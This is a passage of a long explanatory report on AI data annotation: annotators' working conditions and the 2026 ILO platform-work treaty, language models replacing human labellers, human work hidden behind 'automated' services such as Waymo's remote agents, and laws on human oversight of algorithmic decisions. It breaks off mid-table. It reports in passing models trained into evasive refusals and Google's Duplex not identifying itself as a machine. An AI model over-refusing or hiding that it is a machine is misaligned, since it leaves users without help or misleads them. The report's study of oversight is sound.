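For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Julian Posada examined 210 instruction documents and did 55 interviews, mostly with Venezuelan platform workers and staff at an Argentine outsourcing firm. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of ideas, practices and objects that exercises power. Workers' options for dealing with a bad instruction depended on the kind of company they worked for.

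At the outsourcing firm, an annotator's question could go to a reviewer, then a team leader, then a quality analyst, and then the client, who had the final say. Workers could resolve unclear instructions this way, but concerns that challenged the client rarely got that far. One reviewer remembered being sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then deciding she had been wrong.

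Workers on the platforms had no way to send the client feedback. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker who had to label hateful posts, gave the example of "kick the latinos out". As a Latin American, he considered it hateful, but the client did not and would mark his answer as wrong. In another task, workers had instructions not to label an image as "racist", although the researchers recognised it as a joke about murdering Jews in an oven. Instructions often came with threats, such as a warning that people who gave "low quality responses" would be banned and receive no pay. On some platforms, workers banned before reaching the minimum payout of $5 to $12 lost the money they had earned.

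Someone in Gonzalo's position can give the answer the client wants, give their own and risk a penalty, or skip the task. If every annotator chooses the first option, the labels will all match, and an engineer who measures agreement may conclude that the category is clear. High agreement can therefore hide the disagreement that would show an instruction needs changing. An engineer at a German company told the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

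Clients sometimes revise their instructions. One document for labelling street scenes originally told workers how to label pedestrians sitting on the ground, and a later version added people lying on benches or on the ground. The client had apparently not thought of people who sleep on the street. A worker who knows a city where many people do could have pointed this out at the start, but workers had no one to tell.

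Workers have more say over which tasks they accept, but sometimes only a little. An Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues about refusing tasks on moral grounds, but a Venezuelan worker said the platform offered her too few tasks to choose between them. In *New AI lexicon*, Posada (2021) reports that a major technology company's platform included the question "I got a task asking for something illegal. What do I do?" in its FAQ for workers.

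Workers also help each other informally. Venezuelan workers wrote guides in Spanish because many platforms published instructions only in English or in faulty translations. They also warned each other about tasks with software errors that marked correct answers as wrong. This help makes the work easier and probably improves the labels. However, the guides mainly teach workers to give the answers the client wants, so they don't give workers more say over the categories.

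### Unions and lawsuits

Annotators who organise have won some improvements, mainly where they share an employer. Staff at the Argentine firm demanded and won fixed salaries and benefits, as permanent employees instead of contractors. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, reports that Dublin workers at Covalen, a contractor that trains AI for Meta, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay.

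Annotators who complain about their conditions risk losing their work. SOMO cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic had fired workers on Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. A respondent in a study by Raymond and colleagues said that a platform had banned people who complained together about a pay cut. Platform workers often live in different countries and know each other only through online groups, and non-disclosure agreements can prevent them from discussing what they do.

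In December 2024, a former contractor sued Scale AI in San Francisco, claiming that the company had promised him $25 an hour but paid only part of it, and that it had misclassified its workers as independent contractors. Another suit, in January 2025, alleged unpaid overtime and rest periods. These are allegations, though they match what workers told AlgorithmWatch. Independent contractors in the United States have no right to the minimum wage or overtime pay, so a worker who proves misclassification may gain several rights at once.

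### The new international convention

On 12 June 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first binding treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) covers both online work and work done in a particular place, and both employees and the self-employed. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling among the jobs the treaty covers.

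The treaty protects contractors' pay less than employees' pay. Governments must ensure that platform employees earn at least the minimum wage, but they only have to consider extending this to the self-employed. They must also take measures to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and are paid, even if their contract describes them differently. For many annotators, whether the treaty raises their pay will therefore depend on how they are classified.

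The rules on automated management would have helped the Outlier worker who was suspended for three months. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor them and affect their access to work. If such a system suspends a worker's account or withholds their money, the worker can ask for a review, which must have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this requires a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. That reading is reasonable, but the Convention does not define "appropriate", so platforms could argue that a brief check is enough. De Stefano also assisted the workers' side in the negotiations.

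De Stefano also thinks workers could use their right to withdraw from dangerous work to refuse harmful content. The treaty limits this right to an "imminent and serious danger" to life or health, which might be hard for a worker to show when psychological harm builds up over months.

The treaty's rules on pay, safety and automated decisions do not give annotators a right to challenge a client's categories. Gonzalo could ask for a review if a platform suspended him over his labels, but the reviewer might only check the labels against the client's instructions. The treaty protects collective bargaining even for the self-employed, so annotators could try to bargain over the instructions.

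The treaty will take effect only after at least two countries ratify it (Benin Web TV, *Digital economy*, 2026), and it will bind only countries that ratify it. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance. The United States, where many of the companies that buy annotation are based, voted against the treaty.

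## Can AI models take over the annotators' part?

A language model can label an item using the same instructions as an annotator, for a fraction of a cent. On some tasks, its labels are now about as good as a careful person's. But even accurate labels can lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion, and someone still has to write the instructions.

### Crowdworkers and chatbots

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared it with Mechanical Turk workers in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles that political science students had labelled, for example by topic, and gave ChatGPT and the crowdworkers the same instructions as the students. On average, ChatGPT's labels matched the students' about 25 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers' did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003,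 about a thirtieth of the price of a crowdworker's.

"Accuracy" here meant agreement with the students, measured only on texts where two students had agreed, so the comparison left out many of the hardest cases. ChatGPT was also more consistent. Two runs at its default setting gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowdworkers. This consistency doesn't show that the labels are right, since a model can misapply an instruction the same way every time.

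Some crowdworkers were also using chatbots. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, and it flagged 33–46% of the 46 they received, depending on the confidence threshold. At the stricter threshold, it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The sample was small, and the estimate may not apply to workers who only tick boxes, because summarising is laborious work that a chatbot can do easily.

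By 2025, how often online survey participants appeared to use AI models depended heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, who either admitted using a model or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it. They could not confirm who had used one. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

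When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected model use fell, but 29% of the responses were poor. One person answered a question about how companies should combine data with "traffic jam". In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing model-written answers, and others may not have noticed them.

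This undermines the obvious way to check a model's labels, which is to hire crowdworkers to verify them. If the workers ask a chatbot, the researcher is comparing one model with another, and close agreement will look like proof that the model can replace people.

### How good are the labels now?

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated the labelling of 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three PhD students labelled the texts themselves and gave the same instructions to 13 models. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

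| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students, leaving out the oldest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. A group of 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study, did worse. The models and the students had trouble with the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were often unclear. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well.

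The students had no training for the task and did not discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more, which would set a higher standard for the models.

How well a model compares with human annotators depends heavily on which people are chosen. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers were right about 69% of the time, whether or not they claimed expertise in English, and local students were right 81% of the time. A model that scored 75% would do better than the crowdworkers but worse than the students.

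### Writing rules instead of judging answers

A model can also supply the preference labels that train a chatbot, a method called AI feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it at Anthropic to train a model to avoid harmful answers without asking people which answers were harmful. The researchers instead wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution. The method works as follows:

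1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harm, such as one for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
2. The developers instruct it to criticise each answer according to a principle and then rewrite it. They train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The retrained model produces two answers to each request, and a model selects the one that better fits a principle.
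4. These selections serve as preference labels for harmlessness. Together with human labels for helpfulness, they train a reward model, and the rest of the process is the same as with human feedback.

Crowdworkers who compared the models rated the one trained on AI harm labels as less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harm labels.

The method moves influence from the many people who judge answers to the few who write the principles. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the model learned to evade. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain its refusals, and written principles let them pursue this without changing the crowdworkers' preferences. They also told the crowdworkers who compared the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

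Written principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of preference labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. Anyone can read ten sentences and object to one. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should revise them.

Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind its rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Claude uses the document to produce training conversations and rank possible answers. Outside experts and earlier Claude models commented on it, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) credits "several Claude models" along with a few named authors. A long explanation leaves more room for interpretation than a short rule, so the result also depends on how the model applies it. The model's earlier training, which included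 human labels, shapes how it does this, so annotators keep some indirect influence.

Anthropic has also experimented with a constitution based on statements from the public. It kept the statements that enough people in each of two groups agreed with, and about half of the resulting concepts and values overlapped with its own constitution. Staff then converted statements such as "The AI should not do X" into the form that training required, "Choose the response that is more X", a step they described as "subjective mapping". The company's employees therefore still decided the final wording that the model applied.

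Gonzalo, the Venezuelan worker who disagreed with his client about hateful posts, could at least see the posts. If an AI model gave the feedback instead, he might never see the answers or be asked about them. He could read and criticise a published constitution, as anyone else could, but the company would not have to reply.

### When is a replacement justified?

An accuracy figure alone can't show whether a model is good enough to replace an annotator, because annotators also disagree with the majority some of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual annotators. The model and at least three people label the same sample of 50 to 100 items. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether that person's label or the model's matches more of the remaining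 people's labels. If they tie, both get credit.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay each decide whether 100 comments are insulting. With three people and a yes-or-no question, the model does better than Dana only on comments where Dana disagrees with everyone else, including the model, and worse only where the model disagrees with all three people. They tie on all other comments.

| Person left out | Only this person disagrees | Only the model disagrees | Model at least as good | Person at least as good | Does the model win? |
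|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 12 | 8 | 92% | 88% | Yes |
| Eli | 3 | 8 | 92% | 97% | No |
| Fay | 9 | 8 | 92% | 91% | Yes |

To decide who wins, the researcher first subtracts a margin from the person's percentage, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The researcher then tests whether the model's percentage is reliably higher than what remains, correcting for running several tests. With a margin of 10 points, the model wins against Dana and Fay. It does not win against Eli, because although it is only 5 points behind, 100 comments are too few to rule out a true gap of 10. The model still passes, because it only has to win against at least half of the people.

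Without the margin, the model would not win against any annotator, because its leads of 4 points and 1 point could easily be due to chance. Passing therefore means something like being not much worse than a typical annotator, and cheaper. The margins also let a model fall further short of an expert than of a crowdworker, although mistakes in expert work may be more serious.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, and on nine of ten datasets at least one of them passed the test with some form of prompt. Success could vary within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed for questions about colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a border was irregular.

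The original test requires the same people to label every item, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human labels for each item, replacing one with the model's, and checking whether overall agreement falls by more than a set margin. They tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompting method. All of them passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on hate speech or persuasion. None passed on a dataset about loneliness either, although people agreed very strongly on its labels.

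Both tests favour the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did if the larger group dominated. So if three raters in ten recognise a slang word as an insult, a model that never recognises it could still pass. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group whose view matters. This requires knowing who belongs to which group and having enough labels from each.

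### Accurate labels, wrong conclusions

These tests measure how well a model's labels agree with people's, but a study's conclusion can also depend on which items the model mislabels. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and 300 out of 1,000 sentences from each party are in fact right-wing. A model labels 95% of the 2,000 sentences correctly, but all 100 errors are Conservative sentences that it wrongly labels right-wing, perhaps because of the party's usual vocabulary. The researcher finds 40% for the Conservatives and 30% for Labour, and the difference is highly statistically significant even though the true shares are equal.

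In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to wrong conclusions, by accident or on purpose. They call this "LLM hacking". The team repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels gave.

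The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. With GPT-4o, researchers would have found an effect in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. They would have missed 32% of the effects that human labels showed, and found 4% of them in the opposite direction. On one task, some labels led to wrong conclusions half the time despite scoring 93% on a standard accuracy measure.

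A dishonest researcher could easily get a false positive by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one of the 90 or more combinations produced a statistically significant result. Limiting the choice to the seven best models only reduced the figure to 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to register their choice of model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they try.

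Error rates are probably lower with today's models, since GPT-4o was among the best in the study. The comparison also treats human labels as the truth, and a second team of people would probably have reversed some conclusions too, especially those close to the significance threshold. But a better model doesn't remove the manifesto problem, because a few errors are enough to cause it if they all point the same way.

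Human labels are the best protection against false discoveries. When Baumann and colleagues used only 100 human labels and no model labels, they found false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But such a small sample misses many real effects. Corrections that combine both kinds of label also reduced false discoveries, but they increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

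Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts have no clear answer. If 30 texts out of 100 clearly fit a category, 60 clearly don't and 10 could go either way, the researcher would report that between 30% and 40% of the texts fit.

### What people are still hired for

Companies still need people for expert work, which fits the rising demand for bankers and other specialists. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Bavaresco and colleagues, in which labels from 11 models matched those of non-experts better than those of experts. But the gap varies. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, a model was more accurate than linguists in training and came close to a senior researcher. The model saved labelling time, but this took a carefully designed study and a team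 from several disciplines, and experts still had to set up the task and check the results.

Where values are disputed, a model can estimate what a group thinks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct human labels. This is not very surprising, because one person is a poor guide to a varied group. If a model's estimate is as good as four people's average, then averaging 20 people's labels would cut the expected squared error to about a fifth of the model's. Asking the same model 20 times helps much less, because it tends to repeat the same bias. When a model predicts a group's views, the group's members also have no chance to change their minds or object to the question.

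Statistical tests are least helpful for these disputed judgements. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and below 0.1 even a model that labels at random can pass. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of the datasets they used that record people's preferences between generated outputs.

People also need to check the models that grade other models. About 100 items, each labelled by at least three people, are often enough for one check. Each new task needs its own check, because passing one on restaurant reviews doesn't show that a model can judge hate speech. These people must also label the items themselves, a requirement that would have excluded more than four in five people in the Mechanical Turk sample that Xu and Malkin recruited in 2025.

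## When do people do the work of a system presented as automatic?

Some crowdworkers hand in a chatbot's answers as their own. Companies sometimes do the reverse and sell people's work as the output of a machine. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez and colleagues treat this as one of two ways to mislead people about who decides. They separate the question of whether a human has meaningful influence over particular cases from the question of whether a human appears to, which gives four combinations:

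| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor reads a scan with the help of imaging software | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a customer service chatbot has a human name and pauses as if typing |
| No human appears to be | *Faux automation*: a remote worker steers a delivery robot that seems to find its own way | *Full automation*: a computer draws the winners of a lottery |

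A skeuomorphic feature is an ornament that used to have a function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. The human in that cell can be an imitation, like the chatbot, or a real person with no power. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns a driver away because his insurance card is on his phone instead of on paper. The clerk has no authority to make an exception, so by their definition the clerk is not in the loop.

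People can mistake the same service's software for a human and its human workers for software. Google's Duplex telephoned restaurants to book tables in a voice with human hesitations, and in its first demonstrations it did not identify itself as a machine. In 2019, Google told the *New York Times* that humans had started about 25% of the calls and intervened in about 15% of those the software started. People therefore took part in roughly 36% of calls (25% plus 15% of the other 75%).

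### What a mismatch does

Faux automation, in which people do work presented as automatic, leads users to direct their complaints at the wrong target. If users believe that software removes posts from a social network, they will blame the algorithm for a human moderator's mistake, even though more automation might be the remedy. A powerless clerk causes a different problem, because people waste effort arguing when the clerk's presence suggests that a good argument could succeed. Faux automation may also lead people to reveal things that they would keep from a stranger. In 2017, customers of Expensify, an app that processes receipts, were dismayed to learn that Mechanical Turk workers had been reading some of their receipts.

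Presenting human work as automatic harms public debate, because people cannot sensibly discuss whether to automate a task if they are wrong about whether a machine already does it. In an extreme case, technicians at the blood-testing company Theranos secretly ran tests on standard equipment bought from competitors, while the company credited its own device.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often people are misled or how much it harms them. They accept that some mismatches may be worth keeping, such as a care robot that feels human to its patients. They find it harder to imagine a case where permanently hiding the human would be ideal. Their closest example is a firing squad, whose members cannot tell who fired the fatal shot.

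### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

Only some hidden workers affect the customer using the system at that moment. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) draws on a survey with 908 responses and interviews with workers, clients and platform owners to distinguish three functions of platform work in France.

A *trainer* produces or labels data that a model will learn from, for example by reading sentences aloud for a voice assistant. A *verifier* checks a working model's output. One woman spent six months correcting a voice assistant's transcripts by comparing them with short recordings of its users. An *imitator* does the task in the model's place. A former intern described a start-up that sold "automated" luxury travel recommendations, all of which came from workers in Madagascar.

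Trainers work in the learning loop, and imitators work live, in the decision loop. Verifiers can work in either loop. The woman who corrected the voice assistant was in the learning loop, because it had already answered its users and her corrections could help only later ones. Operators at Julie Desk, a French company whose email assistant scheduled meetings, were in the decision loop, because they approved every reply before it went out. The company said in 2016 that operators corrected about 20% of replies.

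Julie Desk also shows how the functions overlap. For eight months, before they had an algorithm, its founders imitated one by answering every request by hand. Their work later served as training material, because they used the patterns they noticed to design the algorithm.

*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes how Uber checked its drivers' identity. If a driver's selfie did not match the photograph on file, perhaps because he had shaved off his beard, the software suspended his account and sent both pictures to an online worker, who might be in India. She had to decide within seconds, before a timer ran out, whether they showed the same man, and her answer determined whether he could pick up his passenger. If she wrongly rejected him, he would probably have blamed the software. Gray and Suri estimate that there were about 13,000 such checks a day in the United States, or one for every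 100 rides.

### Just Walk Out and nate

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave. Cameras and sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them for it. Sims writes in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that the system relied on workers in India to monitor customers. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying that the workers mainly labeled video to improve the model and checked only the small minority of visits where the software could not determine the purchases with confidence.

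In Tubaro and colleagues' terms, Amazon was describing mostly trainers and The Information mostly verifiers. Someone who checks a sale before Amazon charges for it can change that customer's bill, while someone who labels old video can affect only later bills. The same clip could serve both purposes, so settling the dispute would require records of how many bills the workers in India checked and how many they changed, not just a count of the workers.

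The shopping app nate offered to complete a purchase from any online shop with a tap, supposedly by using AI to fill in the order. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, from whom he had raised more than $42 million. According to the prosecutors, he had told investors that the app needed human intervention only in unusual cases. They alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that workers, many of them in a call centre in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand.

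If that is right, people did nearly all the work but had little to decide, because the customer had already chosen the product. They could still make an order succeed or fail. The charges concern what Saniger told investors, and employing people to place orders is not in itself fraud. Julie Desk's founders also began by doing everything by hand, and the company described this openly on its blog.

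### Who helps a robotaxi?

Waymo's chief safety officer confirmed at a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the people who advise its driverless cars work in the Philippines, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). The day before, Senator Edward Markey had asked Waymo and six other companies in letters how their remote assistance worked.

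Most of the companies replied that their staff only give advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, said that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request for help in an ambiguous situation, and an agent answers a question or suggests a path, typically within seconds. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. Tesla wrote that its operators have more direct control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

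All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret. But its staffing sets a rough upper limit. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which provide over 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week:

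70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 hours, or about 1.8 minutes per ride

That would be the average if every agent were busy every minute, with one car at a time. Assuming the cars average 20 miles an hour, they drive about 200,000 hours a week, and agents could be attending to them for at most 6% of that time. The true share must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and do small jobs such as checking whether a car is clean.

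Human Progress (2026) cites the ratio of agents to vehicles as evidence against the idea that Waymo's cars are remote-controlled. For comparison, it reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since loosened the rule. The numbers show that Waymo's software does nearly all the driving. They are weaker evidence of how much the service depends on people, since the few minutes of help may come when a car would otherwise be stuck.

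Agents can also make the outcome worse. The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office points to an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Having the car check the human's judgement reverses the usual arrangement, and it may be a weak safeguard, because a car that requests help with a scene it cannot interpret is badly placed to check the answer.

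Markey's office also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Their median connection delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. Waymo leaves collision prevention to the car; the delay would be a serious problem if agents had to do it. Agents' unfamiliarity with American school bus rules seems a more plausible danger, although Markey's report does not establish where the agent in that incident worked or which licence the agent held.

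Robotaxis are hard to place in the matrix. A passenger sees an empty driver's seat and no sign of the remote agent, which suggests faux automation. But Waymo published an explanation of its remote assistance, with videos, in 2024. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that appearance can be a matter of degree, and a passenger may well know that people sometimes help but not how often.

### A passing stage or a permanent one?

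Developers often treat hidden workers as a temporary step towards full automation. Gray and Suri argue that the attempt to eliminate human labour always generates new tasks for humans, which they call "the paradox of automation's last mile". Social networks, for instance, created a demand for content moderation that software could not meet. Once people have trained a system to do one task, engineers give them another at the edge of what software can do, so the work continues even though each task may be temporary. Waymo's expansion fits this pattern. As the company adds cities, its cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

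Tubaro and colleagues argue that people will always do some imitation of AI, because algorithms will keep failing in some cases and because people are sometimes cheaper. Good training data was expensive when they wrote. Labelling every pixel of an image cost a few dollars, compared with less than ten cents for drawing boxes around the objects in it. A start-up short of money might save by paying people to do the task instead of buying the data to automate it. They add that their forecast depends on AI continuing to learn from data and on investors continuing to fund it.

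Both arguments are hard to test, because any new task confirms them and they make no prediction that could fail by a given date. They also address only whether hidden work exists, not how much of it there is. Waymo told Markey that its cars' requests for help per mile had fallen materially, but gave no figures. If the rate halved while the fleet's mileage tripled, agents would handle 50% more requests, even though a passenger on any given journey would be half as likely to need them. That outcome would be consistent with both Gray and Suri's argument and Waymo's statement.

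The most useful evidence would be the rate of interventions per mile, sale or call over several years. It would have to cover the same places and conditions throughout, because a company can improve its average by adding easy journeys. If the rate kept falling towards zero, the human work would seem temporary. If it levelled off, the service would probably need people for much longer. Google's figures for Duplex are this kind of measure, but they cover only one point in time.

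It would also help to know what happens when nobody answers a system's request for help. An Aurora lorry that pulls over keeps other drivers safe but does not deliver its load, so the business may depend on its specialists even if the lorries rarely call them. Cost also matters, because a company has little reason to finish automating a task that people do more cheaply.

People could still be doing some of the work however good the software gets. After a collision, a senior team at Waymo talks to the passenger and the police and arranges a tow. Better driving would make those calls rarer, but the passenger might still want a person to answer.

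## What does the law require of officials who decide with an algorithm?

When someone loses a benefit, the letter carries an official's name, but a risk score may have determined the outcome. Many laws try to make sure that the official really decides. They differ on what the official has to do and on the consequences if the official only clicks "approve".

### Three kinds of rule

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of American tool, risk scores for criminal defendants and a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Green found three approaches:

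| Approach | Documents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20, all of them laws or bills | The European Union's data protection law, and laws in Kenya and Brazil |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | Canada's directive to federal agencies, and American court rulings on risk scores |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

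All three address an old dilemma. Judges, police officers and caseworkers are supposed to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to the particular case. Lawmakers hope to get consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the official, but in doing so they risk falling into the MABA-MABA trap.

Laws that restrict solely automated decisions vary in strictness. Argentina and Kenya prohibit them by default, while Brazil and Québec allow them but give protections to the people they affect. The most common protection, included in twelve of these laws, is a right to have a person review the decision afterwards. Green objects that this relies on people the decision has already harmed to seek a review, and many of them lack the knowledge or money to do so.

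None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" input defines it precisely, but Green draws three components from them. Officials must be able to disagree with the algorithm, which requires competence and authority. They must understand how it works. They must also weigh all the relevant information rather than depend on the algorithm.

Suppose a caseworker sees a high fraud score for a claimant who missed three appointments. She has the authority to keep paying him, and she knows that the score counts missed appointments. If she doesn't open the file, she won't learn that he was in hospital. The first two components, much like the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, concern what an official is able to do. The third concerns what she does with each case, and Green argues that people seldom meet it even when they have the authority.

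### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, is the model for many of the laws in Green's largest group. It applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. A government therefore needs legislation to automate benefit decisions.

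Such laws restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green points out that, read literally, they don't cover a decision with any nominal human involvement, which gives an agency a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing. He also notes that a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government uses of algorithms, such as criminal justice and child welfare. The restriction has no effect in those cases, although they have caused much of the public protest.

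European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 guidance. Under the guidance, oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatic profiles to people without having any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The guidance is a sensible reading of the law, but courts can interpret the law differently.

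### When the score is the decision

The European Union's highest court considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks and other businesses scores predicting whether a person will repay a loan. A woman the judgment calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

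The German court that heard her case saw a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the score "plays a determining role" in whether a bank gives credit. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That finding was enough for the ruling, which did not depend on how carefully anyone at the bank had read the application.

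The case was about private lending, but Article 22 covers public bodies too. If an office buys a fraud score from a company and stops payments to nearly everyone who scores above a threshold, a claimant could argue that the score is the decision, even though a caseworker signed every letter.

It isn't clear how closely outcomes have to follow a score before its role is "determining". The invented reviewer A approved everything, while D studied every case but had to override a very accurate machine only twice in 1,000. Outcomes in both offices almost always match the machine's answers, so a court that looked only at outcomes might treat D like A. That mistake would do limited harm, because D's office would only have to give people legal protections they didn't strictly need, whereas treating A like D would leave A's claimants without any.

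Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The proposal would restructure the article, but a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

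### Article 14, duty by duty

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems regardless of who signs the decision. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk", which include certain uses in policing, migration, the courts and public benefits. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The company can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the buyer to put in place, or both.

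The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| What overseers must be able to do | What it could mean for a benefits caseworker with a risk score |
|---|---|
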